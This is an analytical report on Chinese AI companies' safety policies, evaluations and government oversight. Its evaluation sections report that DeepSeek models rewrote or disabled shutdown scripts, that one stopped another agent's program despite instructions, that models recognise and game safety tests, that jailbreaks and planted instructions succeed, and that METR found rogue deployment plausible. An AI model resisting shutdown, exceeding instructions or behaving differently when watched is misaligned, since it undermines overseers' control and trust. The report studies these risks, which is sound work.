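DeepSeek decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its own website or programming interface, and each decision needs its own approval. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the website's model has filters that run on DeepSeek's servers and are not included when the weights are published. The company therefore promises to test every candidate for open release without the filters, in all four areas.

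The company then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can already download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for each area, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at finding software vulnerabilities, for example.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
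| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

The five red lines across the four areas come from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where the model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make the harm possible, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) from the Shanghai news site 观察者网. DeepSeek tests a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also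 inclined to. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The tiers are based on added risk. If criminals can already download a model that is better at designing malware, DeepSeek does little extra harm by publishing a weaker one. This argument is sound for a single release, but it can loosen the standard over time. When a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, the reference point rises, and a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval in March may need only the ordinary assessment in June. The least cautious developer would then set the standard for everyone who uses this rule. The red lines don't move in this way, but DeepSeek requires analysis against them only from L2 upwards.

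DeepSeek's latest model might not have reached that level. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) placed the August version of V4 Pro below the strongest open-weight models in every area it examined. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same result, the model would be L1 and the stricter conditions would not apply.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two deputies. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This helps protect evaluators from colleagues' pressure to meet a launch date,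 but a committee of insiders still makes the final decision.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Each future release is to include a statement of which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Readers would learn that the company had found a sufficient safety margin, but not how large the margin was or how anyone had measured it.

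The assessment of V4 Pro is a better check. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. The testers used the model through its programming interface and did not examine its inner workings. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. A second evaluator that had not helped write the framework would be more likely to notice a danger it omits.

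The policy may no longer be in force. On 4 December 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website, and relied on copies that users had saved. It gave no reason for the removal, but said that the document's publication had immediately set off a debate about whether DeepSeek was abandoning open release. The company may have wanted to correct the text or calm that debate, or an official may have objected. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current after the removal.

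Even a brief publication was a change for DeepSeek. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the company had completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks but did not publish the results. In a document on how it filters training data, DeepSeek had said that it "has always prioritised AI security". Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, places this statement in the context of Beijing's tightening oversight of the industry. The statement did not commit DeepSeek to anything, but an outsider could at least catch the company breaking the rules of December 2026.

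### ByteDance's safety department

ByteDance reorganised instead of publishing rules. On 13 October 2026 Seed, the unit that builds its AI models, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Its head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed. Staff came from an existing responsible AI team and part of the chatbot team.

The department is responsible for rules for model behaviour, safety tests, alignment training, protective systems, monitoring, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to an internal email described in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories had mostly left such work to company-wide compliance offices. Seed was reportedly the first in China to give it a department of its own. A compliance office usually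 checks a finished product against the government's rules, while a department inside the laboratory can change how researchers train the model.

Seed began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This promise may be the most valuable part of the announcement, since Chinese companies are short of computing power and can't use the safety researchers' share to train products. Ten new posts are few for a company of ByteDance's size, though they add to the staff who moved from the older teams.

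郑 points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that ByteDance has not disclosed whether its safety department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. ByteDance also has not said which test results would lead it to act. It says it will seek independent testing and work more openly with outside evaluators, which would give outsiders some information if the evaluators could publish their findings. ByteDance's safety decisions could affect many people, because its chatbot Doubao had 382 million active users in June 2026.

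This was ByteDance's second reorganisation in three months. In August the company had reportedly created a separate top-level department for AI data and safety, on a par with Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026).

### Staged and restricted releases

Zhipu and Moonshot changed particular releases. Zhipu carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model in late summer 2026 and then released the weights in stages. Thorbecke does not mention any finding that would have stopped the release, or anyone who could have stopped it. The value of a staged release depends on both. A company that first offers a model to a limited group can find and fix faults while it still controls every copy. But if it has already committed to publishing the weights on a set date whatever the testers report, the stages only delay the risk.

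Concordia AI reported on 29 October that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The value of this depends on whether Moonshot changed the model's weights or added a filter on its servers. A change to the weights would apply wherever the model runs, though a skilled user might train the ability back in. A filter would protect only the hosted service. The reduction also hinders defenders, who use many of the same skills to find holes in their own systems. Thorbecke names no threshold or decision-maker for this change either. An outsider with access to both versions could check part of the claim by giving them the same hacking exercises and comparing the scores.

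Tencent and Alibaba took smaller steps at about the same time. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, which describes the model's abilities and risks and includes third-party evaluations. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. The decision to keep that version closed may have been commercial rather than about safety. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons, and a company that charges for access has good reason not to give its best model away.

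### What pushes companies towards caution, and away from it

Government rules put the most direct pressure on companies, but they mainly concern content. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and already find the existing rules burdensome. A company that does exactly what the state requires will therefore put a lot of work into filters and much less into testing for biological misuse or loss of control.

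The agent guidelines of May 2026 are an exception, since they also call for permission controls, attack detection and third-party evaluation. 郑 notes that this list overlaps with the work of ByteDance's new department, but doubts that regulation alone explains it. Officials could go further and require company safety frameworks, as Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They argue that such frameworks fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing system for emergencies, so regulators would not need to build a new one.

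Regulators can also make companies more secretive. Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous ability may prompt an inspection. The proposed export controls of October 2026 gave companies another reason to be careful about advertising how powerful their models are. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was showing it could cut off the flow of open models.

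Foreign customers give Chinese AI companies a reason to disclose more. Chinese consumers and businesses pay little for text-based AI, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth, and a rising share of the laboratories' revenue comes from outside China. The title of DeepSeek's policy uses the term "systemic risk", which suggests that the company had Europe in mind. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open-weight ones. The EU's code of practice for these models also lists nearly the same four dangers as DeepSeek's policy. The resemblance is too close to be an accident, although DeepSeek could have adopted the European categories simply because they were available and well made.

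Competition can both encourage and discourage safety work. Seed's recruiters described safety as a core capability that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. This is plausible for agents, because a business will not let software into its internal systems if it might leak data or exceed its instructions. It is less plausible for biological weapons or loss of control, where most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. Commercial pressure to release quickly is also strong in a country with nearly 1,000 large language models. In the case of DeepSeek's policy, 刘 doubts whether companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

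Scarce computing power gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to test less. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that engineers spent much of their time adapting models to run on Huawei's. Several people argued that American export controls undermine safety because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Some added that if the US government really cared about safety, it would allow China more computing power.

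The first claim is reasonable, but Chinese companies also have other reasons to want the conclusion. Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so a laboratory that can train a frontier model normally has enough to test it. A company that received more chips could also use them to train a larger model, which would then need more testing. Explicitly reserving computing power for safety researchers, as ByteDance has promised to do, would answer this objection better than a general plea for more hardware.

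Stock markets are a newer influence. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Shanghai's STAR Market lets technology companies list before they make a profit. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic used its prospectus to warn of existential dangers from AI. But shareholders in an unprofitable company are paying for future growth, and they may punish it more quickly for delaying a model than for doing poorly on a safety test. DeepSeek faces less of this pressure. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says its value rests on its status as a national champion and the expectation of state support. It can therefore delay a model as long as the state accepts the delay.

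## How does the companies' practice measure up?

Leading Chinese AI companies publish much less about safety testing than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. In tests of both American and Chinese models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards have usually been harder to break than those of Chinese companies. But xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, do about as badly as the Chinese companies on the main public scorecard. It is much harder to find out what Chinese companies do in private.

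### What the companies publish

The broadest count of published safety tests comes from SemiAnalysis, a California firm that sells research on chips and AI. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the findings. The two middle rows of this table were calculated by subtraction from those figures.

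| What the developer had published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing on safety | 813 | 94.9% |

The timing matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall if it publishes a worrying result a month later.

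The count gives every release equal weight, which probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Developers often release a model in many sizes and versions, and a small translation model doesn't need to be tested for its knowledge of pathogens. The count also goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published such tests. A fairer measure would be the share of each company's flagship models from the past year with published test results, compared with the same figure for American companies. The SemiAnalysis figures cover only Chinese companies.

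Companies may also have tested models without disclosing it, as China Economic Review notes. DeepSeek completed an evaluation of frontier risks that it never published. The CAC requires a security assessment before a chatbot reaches the public, so it is safe to assume that Chinese companies test for forbidden political content even when they don't disclose it.

We can't assume the same about biological weapons or loss of control. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to Zhang, China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time. A company could therefore comply without ever testing for these dangers, and outsiders couldn't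 distinguish it from one that had tested thoroughly but hadn't published the results.

American companies have given outsiders more access than Chinese companies have. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human knowing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, none of them from mainland China.

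That finding about American companies is alarming, and the public knows about it only because four of them cooperated. The lack of a similar finding about Alibaba or DeepSeek is no evidence that their internal models are safer. METR has an interest in pleasing the companies, since it needs their goodwill to keep its access, but this conclusion reflects badly on them.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

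Anyone can test a model once it is on the market, whether or not its developer discloses anything. Concordia AI does this regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its four risk areas are cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

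The platform scores each model separately on capability and safety. The capability score measures how much the model knows or can do that would be useful for causing harm. The safety score measures how reliably it refuses harmful requests or, for loss of control, how honestly it behaves. A Risk Index for each area combines the two scores, so a capable model with poor safeguards gets a high index.

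Concordia AI also lists every model for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for biological capability and 90 for safety, model B scores 60 and 40, and model C scores 50 and 60. C would not be on the list, because B is both more capable and less safe, which makes B more worrying. A and B would both be on it, because whether A is more worrying than B depends on how far you trust A's safeguards to hold. Most of the models on the real list were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

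*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the first report, says that the highest index any model had reached rose over the previous year in all four areas: by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

Companies in the same country differed a good deal. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then safer in the three misuse areas. The biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply, and the loss-of-control risk of Grok, from the American company xAI, increased sharply.

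The results for safeguards were poor across the industry. These figures cover Chinese and foreign models together:

| Test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% refused over 80% of them | 35% refused under 50% |
| Refusing harmful biology questions (SOSBench) | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| Refusing harmful chemistry questions (SOSBench) | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
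| Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks. Results also depend heavily on the questions used. On one biology test, 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, but on the other only 15 per cent did. A company could therefore look responsible or careless depending on which test it published.

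In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them. Listing in advance every situation in which an agent might deceive its operator is much harder.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC in July. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests or the scoring in the new version may explain part of the rise, which would be alarming if it came entirely from the models.

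Concordia AI sells advice to AI developers and needs good relations with Chinese companies and officials, which might tempt it to rate Chinese models generously, but it ranked two American model families as the safest. It also has a professional interest in people taking catastrophic risk seriously, which could bias it towards alarm about every developer.

### Closer tests of DeepSeek

DeepSeek has had more outside scrutiny than most of its Chinese competitors. It commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI, which compared the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with the April version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model outperformed human baselines on some biology tests, and might make some sensitive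 laboratory work easier for people without the training.

V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to get around its refusals. Filters that run alongside the model recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these filters switched on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but the published weights don't include them.

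Concordia AI also tested whether the model would let itself be shut down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, got a similar result with a different DeepSeek model. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. In a separate test involving a long task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

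The fall from 39 to 2 per cent is encouraging, because it suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and would usually follow a clear instruction. Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly. But operators don't always think to give that instruction. Fangcun also said the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in the week after its release, so even a 2 per cent failure rate could mean many failures.

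Fangcun received no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, so it had less reason than a paid evaluator to soften its findings. A young organisation gains publicity from finding faults in a famous model, but Fangcun also reported that V4.1 Flash was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail. Reported incidents with other Chinese agents, such as Kimi K3's behaviour in Frontier Security's test environment, suggest that the problem extends beyond DeepSeek.

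Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently in its shutdown tests, so its 40 per cent figure may not match what the model would do in ordinary use. The research laboratory Neo Research had reported the same weakness in June. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could tell they were being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American models.

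If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the models best at recognising tests will look safer than they are. Until recently those were American models, so some of their lead over Chinese models in older behavioural tests may come from recognising the tests. The effect should matter less for jailbreak tests, in which the tester is openly trying to make the model misbehave.

### Tests by the two governments

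CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese benchmarks. CAICT's was the most regularly updated of the three.

In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu). ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests assessed models that write code, so they provide evidence about insecure software but little evidence about weapons or loss of control. CAICT separately found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce such output.

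CAICT did not name the models in most of its results. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, and the ministry can still follow up privately. But customers can't avoid a high-risk model if they don't know which one it is, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix it.

One result that did name a model shows how CAICT's priorities can differ from those of foreign testers. CAICT and Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before it answers. About 6 per cent of these passages touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Western researchers usually check a model's reasoning for signs of deception. Ant Group had a commercial interest in the result because Alibaba competes with DeepSeek.

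CAICT is also in an awkward position, because it belongs to a ministry responsible for growing the AI industry and runs the benchmark with an alliance of the companies it tests. For the 2026 round, companies could volunteer their models for testing in June and July. CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results, so companies that expected to fail had little reason to volunteer.

The US government has the opposite bias. Its Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious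 instructions planted to divert them from their task. The commerce secretary used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

Those DeepSeek models are now old, and Concordia AI's results suggest that their successors are considerably better. But the American centre, which had reason to find fault with DeepSeek, and Concordia AI, which was working for DeepSeek, both found that the company's safeguards broke too easily under deliberate attack. Their agreement makes the finding hard to dismiss as propaganda.

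### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades the companies themselves, whereas the tests above measure models. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their marks on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The panel included Zeng Yi, who drafted the Beijing principles, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

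| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
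| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, well below the three leaders but above xAI and Mistral, which average 0.49. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, privacy and military use. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review before release. The same four companies failed existential safety, as did Meta and xAI. Since the previous edition, Zhipu had slipped from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F.

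The reviewers gave Chinese law much of the credit for the marks that Chinese companies did earn. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. These rules deserve credit because they can protect people whether or not a company likes them. But a company's compliance isn't evidence of what it would do about a danger the law doesn't mention. The 2026 edition says leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

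The index measures openness as much as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company engaged with the institute's own survey. Zhipu answered it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Those four lost marks for not responding and missed the chance to describe unpublished work. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and a company that disagrees with it will struggle to get a high grade.

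A company can also earn marks for a published promise it has since weakened. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. They still outscored Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek on safety frameworks, because the Chinese companies had published none. I think that ranking is right, since outsiders noticed the American companies' retreat only because they could compare the new policies with the old ones.

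The grades are already out of date for some companies. The institute stopped collecting evidence before Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro and DeepSeek's risk policy. The policy would have given the reviewers something to grade under safety frameworks, but by 4 December DeepSeek had taken it down.

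## Is the stated concern sincere?

The Chinese government's concern about AI risk is probably real, but it ranks below economic growth, technological self-reliance and Party control. Individuals differ, and Andrew Yao has warned of extinction so bluntly that it is hard to doubt he means it. But an official who cares only about China's standing can still send a sincere scientist to speak at a summit, so Yao's fears are weak evidence of what the ministries believe.

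### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials mean what they say and are growing more worried. A catastrophe would kill Chinese people too, the Party dislikes anything it can't control, and leading scientists have been warning its leaders for years. If this is right, the concern should appear in texts written for Chinese officials as well as in those written for foreigners, become more specific as evidence of the risk accumulates, and eventually affect laws and budgets.

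Much of this has happened. Gao Wen published his warning of extinction in Party newspapers, the Third Plenum promised AI oversight in a passage on public safety, and TC260 has made its framework more specific each year. Chinese papers on frontier safety have also multiplied. But the law has barely changed, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much money reaches independent safety researchers.

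A more suspicious explanation is that China voices concern for diplomatic gain. Talking about safety requires little of China, and it could win standing among poorer countries, encourage Americans to slow down, or persuade Washington to loosen its chip controls. If this explanation is right, China would talk about safety most to foreigners, its delegates would steer safety talks towards chips, and Beijing would welcome American proposals to slow down.

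Some of the evidence fits the view that the stated concern is diplomacy. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and Trivium China (2026), a research firm, describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance. It adds that China has neglected many such bodies. But diplomacy doesn't explain why Chinese experts warned Party officials in Chinese. And when American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing rejected the idea.

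The concern may instead be sincere but matter less to the Party than some of its other aims. On this view, officials act on an AI risk when doing so barely interferes with those aims or helps advance one. They would then likely fund research and testing, move quickly against harms that threaten public order, and avoid anything that slows the industry.

This reading fits the evidence best. China's binding rules deal mainly with content, and its cities compete to subsidise AI developers. A 2026 programme in Beijing, for example, gives out vouchers for computing power, according to Lawfare. Nobody has gone on strike over loss of control of AI, but Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, cites a report that drivers organised a strike against robotaxis. Sheehan notes that collective action over economic harm tends to get the Party's attention.

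This explanation's weakness is that it can fit almost any evidence. It would be wrong if officials accepted a large economic loss purely to reduce catastrophic risk, or if they dropped their safety work as soon as foreigners lost interest.

### What sincerity would cost

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would not do it. Suppose a safety measure costs a government c and brings it b in reputation and other benefits. A government that sincerely fears AI also gains v, the value it places on being safer. An insincere government adopts the measure only if b is greater than c, while a sincere one adopts it if b + v is greater than c. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only when c lies between b and b + v.

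For example, suppose a measure against AI risk brings any government side benefits worth 3, and a sincerely worried government values the reduced risk at another 4. If the drawbacks are 1 for a speech, 5 for a rule and 10 for a pause, both governments will make the speech, only the sincere one will adopt the rule, and neither will accept the pause. So a failure to act doesn't prove insincerity, because the fear may be real but too small to outweigh the drawbacks. But if the rule also helps the Party control speech, its side benefits might rise to 6, and the insincere government would adopt it as well.

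| Chinese act | What it cost the actor | What else the actor gained |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches, principles and declarations | Almost nothing | Standing abroad |
| Creating CnAISDA | Very little, since it had no staff or budget of its own | A place among foreign safety institutes |
| The AI Safety Governance Framework | Officials' time | Influence over later standards |
| The 17 companies' safety commitments | Little, since they set no thresholds | Goodwill from the industry ministry |
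| Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 | Some delay | Time to fix ordinary faults |
| ByteDance's safety department | New posts and scarce computing power | Customers' trust in its agents |
| Moonshot's reduction of Kimi's hacking abilities | Probably some customers | Less risk of trouble with regulators |
| DeepSeek's commissioned assessment | A fee, and public evidence of weak safeguards | Credibility with foreign customers |
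| The CAC's checks on chatbots before launch | Delay and expense for every developer | Political control |

The CAC's checks are the most expensive item, but they are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe because the Party would want them anyway. DeepSeek's assessment is more informative, because a company that cared only about appearances would have been unwise to pay for a test it could not edit.

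There is no confirmed case of a Chinese developer withholding its best model because the model was dangerous, or of the government ordering a developer to do so. Either would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern than anything in the table.

### The case for pressure first

Before President Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

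McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon. But he thinks China's leaders worry far more about falling behind the United States, and see safety talks as a way to get technology. His best evidence is the two countries' only official AI dialogue under Biden, held in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, he writes, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

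McGuire also expects China to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington helped cause the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides, after which they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. China's leaders have had no such fright, though they did agree with the United States in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks neither country would give up AI in any other military field.

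He considers three ways to change China's attitude. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China's attitude improves, wait for an AI disaster, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in its chip controls. He favours pressure, which he thinks could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. He argues that a China that far behind would want limits on American models, and would keep its promises for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. Talks could continue meanwhile if they covered only safety and excluded export controls.

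McGuire's point about the 2024 delegation is strong, but his evidence on arms control counts against his remedy. If Chinese strategists believe that the Soviet Union declined because it made concessions to a stronger rival, pressure may convince them that they must catch up before they sign anything. In an early sign of this, Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Eric Xu has also remarked that Chinese developers are too far behind to "feel the risks". If he is right, a wider gap would delay their concern.

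The domestic policy documents that Sheehan studied also cast doubt on McGuire's account of China's motives, because a wish for American chips doesn't explain why the Party would tell its own officials to build an oversight system. McGuire could reply that officials may believe in domestic oversight and still bargain cynically abroad. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't limit what either side builds.

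Chinese experts reject the idea of winning the AI race first. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, asks whether one country's victory would make the shared risks any less real. It wouldn't, and McGuire would agree. His doubt is about whether Beijing would keep a promise.

One of McGuire's charges is that Chinese companies copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, China's commerce ministry flatly denies this. It also argues that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, which is somewhat at odds with its denial.

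### Is the Party's idea of safety itself unsafe?

Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, makes a different objection, which would stand even if every Chinese official were sincere. Colville argues that important parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Under the CAC's standard, developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least monthly. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to drafting the standard, tests whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

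Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but also promoted government-sponsored ones. The Zhipu model stated that Taiwan had no "democratization process". Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry alliance's safety commitments also helped with the standards.

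Some safety researchers count it as a catastrophic risk when AI helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion. By that definition, the Party's safety rules help cause one of the dangers that safety work is supposed to prevent. The advocacy group Human Rights in China says these controls also matter abroad, because the Party wants to shape global AI rules (HRIC, 2026).

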